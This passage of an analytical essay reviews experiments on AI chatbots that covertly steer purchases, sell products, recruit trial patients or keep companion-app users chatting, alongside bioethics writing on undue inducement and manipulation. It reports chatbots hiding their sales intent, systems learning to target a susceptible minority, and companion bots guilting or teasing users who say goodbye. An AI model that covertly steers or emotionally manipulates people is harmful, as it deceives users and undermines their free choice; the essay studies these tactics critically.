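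Akbulut and colleagues suggest several reasons why health was different. The model's built-in safeguards on health topics may have made it duller, and participants found it repetitive and less knowledgeable on those topics. The health cards were also unusually persuasive because they looked like reviews from ordinary users. This chatbot sold supplements no better than a few one-sided testimonials, which any company can write without AI, but the result doesn't show that chatbots can't sell supplements.

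### Who notices, and whether it helps

In the book experiment, people missed the chatbot's bias mostly because they didn't suspect it. Only 22.3% of those who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, but when they named the books it had favored, they were right 80% of the time. Telling the chatbot to hide its intent cut the share who reported bias to 14.6%. It also made the chatbot less effective, because it stopped using some of its strongest tactics. A company that wants to avoid notice therefore loses some sales, though the hidden version still beat the neutral chatbot by about 14 points.

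AI can shift people's choices even when they notice the steering. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) had a shopping assistant based on GPT-4 promote one of two products before participants made a hypothetical purchase. With such a simple choice, 61% of participants noticed the steering. Switching which product the assistant promoted changed the share choosing a given product by 45 percentage points among those who hadn't noticed and by 30 points among those who had. The two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how closely they were reading, so the smaller effect among those who noticed doesn't prove that noticing helped.

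Labels are the usual remedy for hidden advertising. In the book experiment, one group received a warning that the chatbot would promote certain books, and saw a "Sponsored" label on each of them. In that group, 55.5% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% of those who saw no warning or labels. The experiment was too small to show whether the warning and labels helped, since the results are compatible with anything from no reduction to one of about 12 points. The labeled group also took part a few weeks after the unlabeled one, which makes the comparison less reliable. Even a 12-point reduction would have left the chatbot more than 20 points ahead of the neutral version.

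Detection accuracy was surprisingly low, at only 35.1%, even though a label on the screen gave the answer. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people read the label as a fact about the book and did not connect it with the chatbot's arguments. If they are right, accuracy was low partly because of how participants understood the question about bias.

Greubel and colleagues tried a different disclosure. They told investors that the chatbot came from their bank and that the participant playing the bank would get a bonus depending on which fund the investor chose. The disclosure did not change how often investors followed the chatbot's advice. But investors did not know which fund earned the bonus, so they could not easily use the information to discount the advice.

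Neither experiment tested the bluntest disclosure, telling people that the chatbot has instructions to recommend this product whether or not it is the best one for them. They also didn't test putting the sponsored conversation in a separate, labeled place, as OpenAI is doing with its Sponsored Agents. That might work better than labeling one item in a list, since everything the customer reads in that separate place comes from the seller.

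People are also poor at noticing when a chatbot gets its facts wrong. In the opinion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of inaccurate claims a persuader made had almost no relation to whether participants felt their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. The AI made an average of 37 checkable claims per conversation, which gives a reader little time to check any of them.

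Software that looks for manipulative language can also be a poor guide to how far people's beliefs move. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, in some cases while it pursued a hidden aim such as making them more dependent on it. The researchers then scored the conversations using several published methods for detecting manipulation. Almost none of the scores correlated with how far people's beliefs had moved. The exception was a simple 1 to 5 rating of overall persuasiveness, which had a weak correlation of 0.14.

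The DeepMind experiments had similar results. In conversations about public policy, telling the model to manipulate people raised the share of its replies containing a manipulative tactic from 8.8% to 30.3%, but did not make it significantly more effective. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's views. A company might therefore lose few sales by removing all such language from its chatbot.

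### Does personal data add power?

Adaptive persuasion can use a profile that the system has before the conversation starts, with facts such as age, politics or personality. It can also use what the system learns during the conversation. Most experiments have tested profiles.

Some studies found that tailoring messages to people's profiles helps persuade them. Matz and colleagues (2024) used generative AI to write short messages suited to people's psychological profiles, on topics including consumer products, health and politics. According to Akbulut and colleagues, these messages were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones.

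Another frequently cited result is weaker evidence for the effect of personalization than it looks. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro, Gallotti and West compared GPT-4, given demographic facts about its debate opponents, with human debaters who had no such facts. GPT-4's odds of persuasion were 81.2% higher, but that figure combines the effect of the data with any advantage GPT-4 already had over humans. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) nonetheless cites it as proof that personalization raises the odds by that much over a persuader without personal data.

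The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), covered almost 77,000 people in Britain and 91,000 conversations, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Oxford researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*. Akbulut and colleagues describe the effects of personalization in that study as small and say that the factual richness of the replies mattered more. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) calls personalization in that study ineffective.

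The studies may disagree partly because they compared different things. A short generic advertisement leaves more room for improvement than a long conversation packed with facts, which probably touches on the reader's concerns at some point even without a profile.

"Tailoring" also covers different things, as *Personalized to Persuade* points out. A message can signal that it is meant for a particular reader, tell her something about herself, or address what matters most to her decision. Mentioning a patient's grandchildren is an example of the first, and telling a woman with bad knees which exercises she can do is an example of the last. There is no reason to expect these two to work equally well.

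Results from 2026 remain mixed. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, showed people social media posts from cancer charities and let them share out a 10-cent bonus. Some posts suited the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, some were generic, and some suited a very different reader. In the second of two experiments, the well-matched posts raised more money than the generic ones. In the first, they did no better than the generic ones, but the mismatched posts did worse. Tailoring a message can therefore hurt a company's results if it guesses wrong about the customer.

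The evidence on tone is also unclear. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reviews experiments that varied a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality in conversations about charity. These changes affected how much people trusted the chatbot but did not consistently change whether they donated.

A person's profile is not much use for predicting whether they will be persuaded. When Shen and colleagues asked four AI models to predict how far each person's belief would move, adding demographics and personality scores helped one model and made little difference to the other three.

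Much of the evidence on how AI adapts within a conversation comes from simulated people. In *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), giving the model a simulated user's previous answer changed opinions less than giving it the user's characteristics. *Ψ-Bench* (2026) found that an accurate profile made an AI persuader more successful, while an inaccurate one had little effect. The main difficulty was inferring the profile from the conversation, and a small model trained to do that improved the results. Simulated users may reveal their characteristics more or less readily than real users do.

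The book experiment offers some evidence from real people. Its chatbots had no profiles of readers, only what each reader told them about books, yet readers chose sponsored titles three times as often as they would have by chance. Readers chose a sponsored book more often in conversations where the chatbot tied sponsored books to their stated tastes. People who want help choosing have to say what they want, so a chatbot can get useful information without buying any data.

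In most of these experiments, a model received some facts about a person and predicted what would appeal to her. The fitness company's software can instead use a record of which messages led similar people to sign up. Small gains from demographic profiles are therefore weak evidence of how much a company could gain from its own sales records. An average can also hide a large effect on a few people, such as the susceptible 2% of simulated users in the training experiment by Williams and colleagues.

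### What is missing for sign-ups

The experiments probably overstate what a chatbot could do on a company's website. The participants were paid to take part, and most had to hold a conversation before they could finish. Hackenburg and colleagues note that their conversations, which typically lasted 14 minutes, would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. Visitors to the fitness company's site can leave after one line. In Meta's test on real Facebook users, the trained advertising model raised the click rate by only a fraction of a percentage point, far less than the 34 points in the book experiment. But Meta's test compared one AI system with another, so it doesn't measure the full effect of AI advertising.

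In other respects, these experiments may understate how far AI can shift people's choices. The persuaders in the main experiments with people had only written instructions and had not learned from thousands of earlier sales. Each conversation also stood alone, whereas a company can write to the same person again the next day. Salvi and colleagues point out that a real advertiser would promote products that suit the customer, which should be easier than promoting books picked at random.

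The gap is wider for medical research, because nobody in these experiments was deciding whether to join a drug trial, and the people making health decisions chose between invented supplements. Participants also had no prior relationship with the canvassers or chatbots. Hackenburg and colleagues observe that messages can be unusually effective within an existing relationship, such as when doctors write to patients. Patients might extend some of their trust in doctors to a hospital's chatbot.

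A proper test for the fitness app would randomly give some visitors no sales message, some a plain statement of the price and terms, and some whatever the trained system chose for them. It would count how many in each group signed up, how many were still subscribed after the first charge, and how many regretted signing up. Companies are well placed to run such a test because they already withhold messages from random groups to measure the messages' effect.

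## When is an inducement undue, and can a message be undue without a reward?

Ethicists developed their accounts of undue inducement with money in mind. Their usual case is a researcher who offers a large payment to a volunteer who badly needs money. But the fitness company's chatbot offers every visitor the same free month and changes only the words around it, and the hospital that uses the other chatbot may pay its cancer patients nothing. Whether the chatbots' messages can be undue inducements depends on why a large payment would be wrong.

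### Does there have to be a serious risk?

The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel argued in *Ending Concerns about Undue Inducement* (2004) that charges of undue inducement in medical research are almost always mistaken. He wrote that a trial that meets the other ethical requirements cannot unduly induce anyone, because those requirements already rule out a substantial risk of serious harm.

*Ethics in Health Care*, an article on inducement, quotes Emanuel, Currie and Herman's definition of undue inducement, which has four conditions. Someone offers a person something valuable. The offer is so large that it is "irresistible in the context". It leads the person to judge an important decision badly, and the bad judgment exposes them to a risk of serious harm. An ethics committee approves a study only if the risks are reasonable, so the last condition should never hold in an approved study.

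Stuart Rennie observed in Bioethics Today's *Unduly Induce Us, Please* that the ethical judgment here depends entirely on the condition about risk. If Emanuel is right, nothing in principle stops researchers from offering huge sums to people who join a low-risk study. Emanuel would probably accept that. He has pointed out that employers and shops use inducements all the time, and that daily life would be very different if people treated them all as unethical.

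Emily Largent and Holly Fernandez Lynch (2017), in *Paying Research Participants*, adopt most of this definition. They consider an offer undue if it leads someone to choose unreasonably by her own values and interests. They imagine a neighbor, Cate, who would rather stay indoors after a blizzard. If it is reasonable for her to shovel a driveway for nothing, it is still reasonable when somebody offers her $1,000. But if she has a heart condition that could make shoveling fatal, a large enough offer might lead her to risk her life, and that offer would be undue.

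But they call Emanuel's claim about approved research "too expansive". A committee judges whether a study is reasonable for the kind of person it recruits, but some people have reasons against joining that the committee cannot know about. A study might carry a small risk of numb fingers, which most people could live with but which would end a concert pianist's career. A Jehovah's Witness might enroll, for the money, in a study that requires a blood transfusion. Other people may hide a medical condition that should exclude them. Penn LDI's *Payment, Lying, and Research Eligibility* describes an experiment in which Fernandez Lynch and her colleagues found that payment led people to lie about whether they were eligible, but the amount made no difference.

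Largent and Fernandez Lynch accept that a few people like the pianist will still enroll, because cutting everyone's pay to protect them would underpay the majority, slow recruitment and leave research to people poor enough to accept very little. They want committees to ask whether a payment is high enough instead of whether it is too high. This view has gained support. In *Pursuing Fair and Just Compensation for Research Participants*, an open letter with 64 signatories, Abadie, Anderson and colleagues (2025) say underpayment is far more common than undue influence. They quote Jerry Menikoff, who said in 2022, as head of the HHS office for research protections, that payment "almost never" amounts to undue influence.

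### Or is it about control over the decision?

HHS's advisory committee took a different view in 2019, which did not require harm. It described two people considering the same acceptable study. A woman worries about the risks, but she has asked about them and understands them, and she joins because she needs the money. A man is so desperate for money that he doesn't want to hear about the risks. The committee considered only the man unduly influenced. The study is as reasonable for him as for her, but the payment has stopped him from thinking about it.

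Grant and Sugarman (2004), in *Ethics in Human Subjects Research*, also say the problem is that an incentive can corrupt a person's judgment. They find most incentives innocuous, but worry when the volunteer depends on the researcher, when the study is very risky or degrading, or when only a large sum can overcome a strong aversion, especially one based on principle. They also object to treating an incentive as a simple trade, because it is a way of getting people to do what you want and therefore a form of power, like persuasion and coercion. They count seduction among the things that can unduly influence people, so their account of undue influence does not require a reward.

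Two groups of ethicists, Appelbaum, Lidz and Klitzman (2009) and Nelson and colleagues (2011), wrote about payment as a possible form of control over someone's decision. According to *The ethical permissibility of financial incentives* (Al, Brehaut and colleagues, 2026), both groups added a condition. Appelbaum's group required that the payment lead a person to ignore or undervalue the risks, and Nelson's group required that the risk be serious enough to damage the person's welfare.

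Al and colleagues think control is objectionable even without either addition. They distinguish three things people have called undue inducement. A payment may distort someone's view of the risks, tempt her to conceal that she is ineligible, or be irresistible to her although she does not want to take part. They dismiss the concern about distortion because experiments have not found it, and they think better screening can deal with concealment. They defend irresistibility as a reason to limit payments. Suppose a patient distrusts a hospital and does not want to join its trial, but cannot bring herself to turn down the money. If she joins, they think she does so against her will, even if the trial is safe and she fully understands it.

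Their proposed limit of 100 euros applies only to incentives, which are payments meant purely to motivate, and not to travel costs or compensation for a volunteer's time. People who review research make the same distinction. In the survey by Largent, Grady and others that Al and colleagues cite, 97% accepted reimbursing healthy volunteers but only 58% accepted using money to motivate them.

Al and colleagues admit that they have little evidence for the figure of 100 euros, and that what counts as a large sum varies between groups. They also concede that people often do things voluntarily for money, such as going to work. To distinguish these cases from undue inducement, they borrow an idea from the philosopher John Christman and ask whether a person would feel alienated from her decision if she reflected on how she came to make it. They suggest more regret and more dropouts than in similar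 trials with smaller payments as indirect signs.

It is difficult to tell when an offer that is hard to turn down becomes one that a person cannot resist. The woman in the advisory committee's example would rather not join but does so for the money, and the committee considered this a free choice. Largent and Fernandez Lynch would add that she may have decided that her finances matter more than her other worries. Al and colleagues could call her participation involuntary only if she felt alienated from her decision, which nobody can observe when she signs the form.

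### What payment does to people's judgment

The strongest evidence comes from Halpern, Volpp and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness and ethics of incentives for research participation*. They randomly varied how much money they offered patients to join two real trials, one on ways to quit smoking and one on getting hospital patients to walk. The table shows the share who agreed.

| Trial | No payment | Smaller payment | Larger payment |
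|---|---|---|---|
| Quitting smoking (654 people) | 21.8% | 35.9% ($200) | 47.1% ($500) |
| Walking in hospital (642 people) | 45.4% | 48.1% ($100) | 43.0% ($300) |

Money more than doubled enrollment in the smoking trial but did not increase it in the walking trial. To test for undue inducement, Halpern and colleagues asked patients how risky the research seemed. If money makes people overlook risk, larger payments should increase enrollment most among those who think the study is risky. They found no sign of this in either trial, and the results were precise enough to rule out an effect as large as the limit they had set. Larger payments also had no significant effect on how long people spent on the risk sections of the consent form or how well they understood the trial.

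Ngo, Kim and Chiong (2021) questioned this definition of undue inducement in their commentary *Evidence for the Ethics of Incentivizing Clinical Trial Enrollment?*, because it may not capture other concerns that bioethicists have raised. According to MDedge, Halpern replied that "an ounce of data is worth a pound of conjecture". The objection is fair, because the main test would not detect patients who see the risks clearly and join against their will. But Halpern and colleagues also measured how coerced people felt, and this feeling did not rise significantly with payment, even at $500. This is some evidence against the worry about irresistible payments. Neither trial resembled a first-in-human drug trial, though, where the risks are much greater.

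High payment may even make people more careful. In *Informative inducement*, Cryder, London and colleagues (2010) varied the payment for potentially risky studies in three experiments. Higher payments made people more willing to take part, but also made the studies seem riskier, and people spent longer looking at the risk information. They apparently took the high payment as a sign of risk.

Mantzari, Vogt and Marteau (2014), in *Does incentivising pill-taking 'crowd out' risk-information processing?*, tested whether this caution persists when people are distracted. They recruited 275 people, mostly students, for a fictitious trial of a memory pill, and offered them nothing, £25 or £1,000 beyond their travel expenses. People offered nothing spent an average of 38 seconds on the page about the pill, compared with 304 seconds for those offered £1,000. The pattern reversed among people who also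 had to memorize five digits. Those offered nothing spent an average of 133 seconds on the page, and those offered £1,000 spent 49.

According to the paper, participants saw the digits only after they had left the page about the pill, so memorizing them could not have changed how long people spent there. The reversal may be due to chance, since the groups were small. Payment did not change how risky people thought the pill was or how much they knew about its side effects. If distraction does remove the caution that a high payment causes, a company could exploit that by making its offers when people are tired or busy.

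Another experiment tested whether a larger payment changes the information people choose. In *An experimental test of whether financial incentives constitute undue inducement in decision-making*, Ambuehl (2024) offered 671 American students either $3 or $30 to eat whole insects, including mealworms and mole crickets. Before deciding, most of them could choose between a video of reasons for eating insects and one of reasons against. Of those given the choice, 81.2% chose the encouraging video when offered $3, and 88.7% did when offered $30.

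Ambuehl shows that a perfectly rational person would do the same, so this behavior need not mean that money is clouding judgment. When the pay is high, wrongly refusing means giving up more money, so it makes sense to look for reasons to accept. He then tested whether the students had chosen badly. After deciding, they had to look at, touch and smell the insects and state the lowest payment they would accept. About a fifth of choices at $3 were mistakes, meaning that the student had agreed for less than this amount, compared with just under a tenth at $30. Allowing the offer at $3 but banning it at $30 would not have made the students better off, however much weight one gives to those who lost.

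Smaller sums can also increase recruitment. In *Does offering an incentive payment improve recruitment to clinical trials*, Jennings, MacDonald and colleagues (2015) sent invitations for five trials to 1,015 patients in Scotland. About half of the letters offered £100 for attending a visit and agreeing to be screened. The offer raised the share who signed a consent form from 15.7% to 20.8%. The study did not measure how patients judged the risks, so it does not show whether the payment worked in an objectionable way.

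It does bear on another argument by Al and colleagues, that large incentives would mostly attract poor people and so put the burdens of research on them. In Scotland, the £100 did not significantly raise responses from the most deprived areas. Halpern and colleagues found no sign that payment attracted people with low incomes more strongly than others. Benson, Patel and colleagues (2026) later analyzed the same trials in *Financial incentives to address representativeness in randomized clinical trials* and found that incentives were associated with smaller enrollment gaps between Black and White patients. Al and colleagues base their argument more on healthy volunteers, who are already mainly poor. They say that anyone who expects higher pay to change this has to prove it, but they have no direct evidence that higher pay would make the imbalance worse.

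### When only the message changes

The evidence on payment is reassuring, but most of it does not apply to wording. A payment of $1,000 acts as a kind of warning, because people wonder what the money is for. A friendly message that mentions a patient's grandchildren gives him no reason to be suspicious, and may well put him at ease. Ambuehl's students also picked their own videos, whereas an adaptive system would pick the video for them. A rational person might look for encouragement, but that does not justify software that shows people encouragement because it gets more sign-ups.

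Emanuel's definition, taken literally, does not cover the fitness company's false deadline, because the company offers everyone the same free month, which is not excessive. He was defining only undue inducement, and he can still condemn the deadline as a lie. We can test whether his reasoning also works for messages by replacing the excessive offer with a message that makes people judge badly. The false deadline would then be acceptable unless it led to serious harm, and losing $15 a month is not serious harm for most people.

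Emanuel can be relaxed about inducements in research because a review committee has already checked the risks. Nobody does that check before a chatbot sells someone a riskier product, such as a high-interest loan. The advisory committee likewise thought payment was more worrying outside research, where there may be no independent assessment of what people are agreeing to.

Even in research, the safeguard protects typical participants, and an adaptive system may recruit atypical ones. Suppose a trial has 1,000 eligible patients, and joining would be unreasonable for 50 of them, for reasons like the pianist's. A plain notice brings in 200 people, including two of the 50. The hospital then uses a system trained to raise enrollment, and it brings in another 60, including 20 of the 50. The committee was right that the trial is reasonable for the typical patient, but joining is unreasonable for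 a third of the patients the system added.

The system could do this as a side effect of selecting people whose answer a message can change, since people with good reasons to refuse are still available to persuade after the plain notice has gone out. But a strong reason to refuse usually makes someone harder to persuade, so the system might instead select these people less often. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger. The experiment by Williams and colleagues, in which a model learned to treat a susceptible 2% of users differently, shows only that a system can single out a small group if doing so earns rewards.

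Largent and Fernandez Lynch excuse committees from protecting the pianist because no committee can examine every participant's life. That excuse is weaker for a hospital with a chatbot. If the pianist tells the chatbot that he is worried about his fingers, the hospital has the information the committee lacked. It could have the chatbot tell him that this is a serious reason not to join and refer him to a doctor. A system rewarded for enrollment would instead learn whether changing the subject gets more people to sign up.

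Their argument about trade-offs does not apply here either. They tolerate a few cases of undue influence because lower payments would hurt everybody else. Removing a false deadline, or no longer writing to people at the hour when they tend to give in, lowers nobody's payment and takes nothing else away from other patients. The trial may fill more slowly, which is a real drawback.

The advisory committee's reasoning carries over more easily. The committee asked whether a payment inhibits people from considering the risks, and one can ask the same about a message. Researchers could repeat the experiment by Halpern and colleagues, varying the wording instead of the payment. Patients would receive either a plain invitation or a message the trained system chose for them, and the researchers would check whether the system was especially good at persuading those who thought the trial was risky.

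Irresistibility applies best to messages, because Al and colleagues object to control, and control does not require money or danger. A patient who has said no twice and gives in to the fifth message, sent late at night, has a complaint similar to that of a patient who could not turn down the cash. Christman's test may even suit messages better than payments. Patients know when they have been offered money, but most would not know that software chose the hour because they tend to agree late at night, and learning this could well make a patient feel that the decision was not really his. In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, some people gave up their book once they learned which ones the chatbot had been promoting.

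But a message has no unit comparable to euros. Converting its effect on consent into money would give a different exchange rate for every study. The £100 offer in Scotland raised consent by about 5 percentage points, while in the two trials by Halpern and colleagues, $200 raised it by 14 points in one and $300 did not raise it at all in the other. A limit based on the size of the effect could also rule out messages that nobody should want to forbid, since a hospital might gain 5 points by telling patients that it pays for their taxis. A committee could easily count messages and limit their number, but one message at the right moment may raise consent more than ten others.

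Al and colleagues reassure researchers that a limit on payments need not hurt recruitment, because money is only one of 93 techniques for changing behavior and some of the others may be more acceptable. Al also led the 2023 proposal, which Merz attacked, to let researchers use some of those techniques. By Al and colleagues' own reasoning, people would have to be able to resist these techniques too. A hospital that responds to a cap on payment by optimizing its messages replaces an influence that patients can see and committees can measure with one that is much harder to see or measure.

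### Is the product to blame?

Emanuel would probably reply that all this blames the wrong thing. He wrote that charges of undue inducement tend to express "displaced and mislabeled" concerns about other aspects of research. If a loan ruins people, the loan is bad, however the lender advertises it, and someone should check its risks if nobody has. If the product is reasonable, a persuasive message only leads people to a reasonable choice.

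He is largely right about dangerous products. If a lender charges ruinous interest, a regulator should worry about that before the chatbot's tone. Banning the loan protects people from every message about it, including future ones.

The reply fails when a product is good for some people and bad for others, which is true of most things people sign up for. In the fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues, each fund was the better one for some investors, so a reviewer would have had to approve both. Yet far more people chose the wrong fund when a chatbot promoted it than when they had no advice. The funds and fees were the same in both groups, so the funds could not have been at fault, and reviewing them more strictly would not have helped.

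Emanuel could still say that the investors lost only a few pence, which is too little to call the inducement undue. That may be so, but it is a disagreement about the name. Someone has still led people to make worse decisions than they would have made alone, and a company that does this to a million customers causes a large total loss even if each customer loses little.

### Discounts sized to a person's breaking point

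A system can also adapt the offer itself. One visitor to the fitness site might subscribe at $14 a month and another only at $6. If the company can predict this, it can offer each the smallest discount that will work.

Defining undue inducements as excessive offers works poorly for a system that predicts people's breaking points, because the company makes each discount as small as it can. A limit of 100 euros would not solve the problem either. Twenty euros may be irresistible to somebody who cannot pay an electricity bill due tonight, and the system would identify that person.

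Small offers set at the lowest amount people would accept can also leave them worse off than generous ones, because people may be wrong about what they are agreeing to. Students in Ambuehl's experiment stated the lowest payment they would accept to eat insects both before and after handling them, and the amount changed by an average of $6.68, sometimes up and sometimes down. A student who would have eaten the insects for $10 but receives $30 can still come out ahead if the experience is worse than he expected. If he receives exactly $10, any unpleasant surprise makes the deal a bad one.

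In research, payments of this kind would conflict with existing advice. The advisory committee recommended that everyone in a study receive equal compensation, adjusted for local prices and for what each person does. It was writing about pay for time and effort, but its reason, equity, also applies to incentives. Largent and Fernandez Lynch add that fair pay should not depend on a person's alternatives, since otherwise people with few ways to earn money would receive less for the same blood tests. A system that looked for the lowest acceptable payment would pay those people less, and the complaint would then be exploitation, because the offers would be too small.

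In commerce, the effect can be the reverse, with the largest discounts going to the most reluctant customers, who often have the least money to spare, while keen customers pay full price. That isn't sinister if the company is predicting how much the app is worth to each visitor and offers her a lower price that she is free to refuse. It is different if the company is predicting when her resistance will run out and holds the discount back until one in the morning. She might have accepted the same $6 at noon, but she would have been better able to refuse it then.

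## When does influence without a threat or a reward become manipulation?

Even a discount that a company holds back until a customer is tired gives her something, but most messages that ask for a sign-up offer nothing new. A chatbot chooses a fact, a tone or a time of day, and the person agrees. Nobody has threatened her or offered her a reward, so if something has gone wrong, it is probably manipulation.

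### Six ways to get someone to agree

Research ethicists have written mostly about threats and money. Mandava and Millum (2013), in *Manipulation in the Enrollment of Research Participants*, looked at other ways researchers can fill a study. They start with an imaginary Dr. Khan, whose trial of a blood-pressure drug is recruiting too slowly. A colleague tells him to use the "white coat effect" because these patients don't like to refuse a doctor. The colleague says a nurse should show patients into Khan's office and make them wait, and then Khan should sit behind his desk in his coat and stethoscope and personally ask them to join. Khan would not be threatening, paying or lying to anyone.

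To work out what is wrong with this advice, Mandava and Millum ask whether an influence changes a person's options or only how she sees them, and whether it respects her autonomy, meaning her right to make the decision herself. These two questions give six kinds of influence, illustrated here with examples from the fitness app.

| Influence | What the influencer does | Respects autonomy? | Example |
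|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Honestly shows how facts bear on the person's own reasons | Yes | Mentioning exercises for bad knees |
| Offer | Makes the person better off if she agrees | Yes | A free month |
| Deceptive manipulation | Deceives her about facts relevant to the decision | No | A false deadline |
| Motivational manipulation | Gets her to act on a desire that she would reject as a reason if she thought about it | No | Making her feel rude for leaving the chat |
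| Circumstantial manipulation | Wrongfully changes her situation so that agreeing becomes the reasonable thing to do | No | A "free" fitness test that turns out to show results only to subscribers |
| Coercion | Threatens to make her worse off if she refuses | No | Threatening to publish her weight unless she renews |

Mandava and Millum's example of motivational manipulation is a member of the Hare Krishna movement who gives a passerby a flower and then asks for a donation. The passerby has no wish to support the movement and knows exactly what is going on, but she pays because she would feel bad about walking off with the flower. Dr. Khan would be doing something similar by using his patients' wish to please an important person, which has nothing to do with whether the trial is a good idea for them. Mandava and Millum also include offers deliberately made so tempting that people will accept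 them against their better judgment. A discount held back until one in the morning could be such an offer.

They don't object to every mental shortcut. In northern Ghana, some residents trusted the Navrongo Health Research Centre because its earlier projects had improved health in the district. A researcher from the center can mention where he works if his study is like those projects, but if it would help only his career, he is manipulating people by mentioning the center. Similarly, the cancer hospital's patients trust it because it has treated them, but treating them is not the main purpose of a first-in-human trial. A chatbot that relies on the hospital's good name is therefore using trust that the hospital earned by doing something else.

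### Manipulated people can still give valid consent

Mandava and Millum conclude that, of the three kinds of manipulation, only deception makes consent invalid, because a deceived person doesn't know what she is agreeing to. In their view, the other two leave consent valid but are still wrong unless they achieve something valuable enough and less objectionable methods wouldn't work.

They reach the conclusion about consent by asking why coercion invalidates it. A threat excuses someone from an agreement only if it leaves her no reasonable alternative, as a gun does and a threat to splash her shoes does not. The woman with the flower could have walked on, so she can't demand her money back later.

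Mandava and Millum take a research example from a vaccine trial in the Gambia, where some mothers told interviewers that they had enrolled their children because they saw other mothers joining. They imagine a later research team that uses this knowledge and lets the most enthusiastic mothers speak first at its information sessions. The team would be manipulating the other mothers, but their consent would be valid because they would still understand the study and be able to refuse. If the pressure upset a mother so much that she could no longer weigh the decision, her consent would be invalid because she had lost the capacity to give it.

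Mandava and Millum's example of justified manipulation also comes from northern Ghana, where researchers need a local chief's approval before they approach anyone. People may then join mainly out of deference to the chief, but the research could not take place without him. Dr. Khan can't justify manipulation this way, because his trial isn't important enough and he could just explain it to people. For early cancer trials, Mandava and Millum think the expected knowledge would have to be extremely valuable, because the patients themselves may not benefit. The hospital would also need to show that honest invitations could not fill its trial, not just that they would fill it more slowly.

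The conclusion about valid consent is very permissive online. Anybody can close a chat window, so almost every patient has a reasonable alternative, and almost any message that doesn't deceive her leaves her consent valid. But the Common Rule also requires researchers to minimize the possibility of undue influence, and they could fail to do that even if every patient's consent were valid.

Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp had earlier proposed a scale of control, running from coercion to persuasion, in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986). Manipulation can fall anywhere along the scale. In their view, a decision is a person's own if nobody else substantially controls it. Mandava and Millum object that this account gives no way to tell when manipulation is substantially controlling. They also find its category of manipulation too broad, since it includes ordinary offers.

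A scale does have an advantage for adaptive messages, because it allows small pressures to add up. A patient who could easily have refused one late-night message may find the fifth much harder to refuse. Asking whether she had a reasonable alternative would miss this, because the answer is the same each time. But the scale has no unit, and the increase in sign-ups can't serve as one, because useful facts also raise sign-ups.

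### Chatbots that don't want to say goodbye

The Hare Krishna example is an anecdote, but an experiment has tested something similar. AI companion apps offer friendship or romance with a chatbot, and some users say goodbye to the chatbot before they log off. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how the chatbots reply.

The researchers tested six popular companion apps with simulated users. In each conversation, GPT-4o wrote four messages to the chatbot, and then software sent a standard goodbye. The researchers collected 200 replies to the goodbye from each app and judged which were emotionally manipulative. Across five of the apps, 37.4% were, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Some made the user feel guilty for leaving so soon, and others hinted at something the user would miss. The sixth app, Flourish, which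 is designed for mental wellness, produced no manipulative replies, so a companion app can evidently operate without them.

To test whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 people chat with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered with one of six replies, picked at random. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average number of further messages | Average seconds stayed |
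|---|---|---|
| Polite farewell | 0.23 | 16 |
| Plea not to leave, because the chatbot needs the user | 0.93 | 42 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 |
| Complaint about getting no answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Pretend grab at the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| Hint of "one more thing" to say | 3.60 | 98 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer than the polite one did. The researchers then read 250 conversations in which people had written back to a manipulative reply. In about three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite, and one told the chatbot to take care of itself. This looks like motivational manipulation, because someone who wants to leave but stays to spare a program's feelings is probably acting on a desire she would reject as a reason if she thought about it.

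The hint of one more thing is a less clear case, although it was by far the most effective. Everyone in the sample who responded to it was curious, and asking "what is it?" is a normal response. The hint was a small deception if the chatbot had nothing to add, but there may have been nothing wrong with it if the chatbot did have something useful to add. A follow-up experiment found that, compared with the polite farewell, the hint made people more curious but no more likely to think they would enjoy continuing.

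The experiment doesn't quite support De Freitas and colleagues' description of these people as staying longer than they intended. The researchers had told everyone to say goodbye when the 15 minutes were up, so saying goodbye didn't necessarily mean that someone wanted to leave. They also didn't ask anyone afterwards whether they regretted staying. And an extra minute of chat is a much smaller commitment than a subscription.

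In a last experiment, 1,137 other people each read one of these exchanges and rated it. They considered all five replies more manipulative than a neutral one. The plea and the pretend grab made them more likely to say they would stop using the app and warn others about it, but the hint had neither effect. A company that looked only at complaints and cancellations could therefore conclude that its most effective trick was harmless.

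A visitor to the fitness site who types "I'll think about it" is signaling that they want to end the conversation, just as if they had said goodbye. A system that learns from sign-ups will try different replies, and the ones that keep people talking give it more chances to sell.

### Does manipulation have to be hidden?

Some philosophers would say that the woman with the flower was not manipulated, because she could see what was happening. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2019 that manipulation is hidden influence. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* quotes their explanation that people are unaware of such influence and could not easily become aware of it if they tried to understand what was affecting their decision. This definition neatly separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which both happen in the open. It also fits adaptive persuasion well, since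 patients can't see why software picked a particular message or hour for them.

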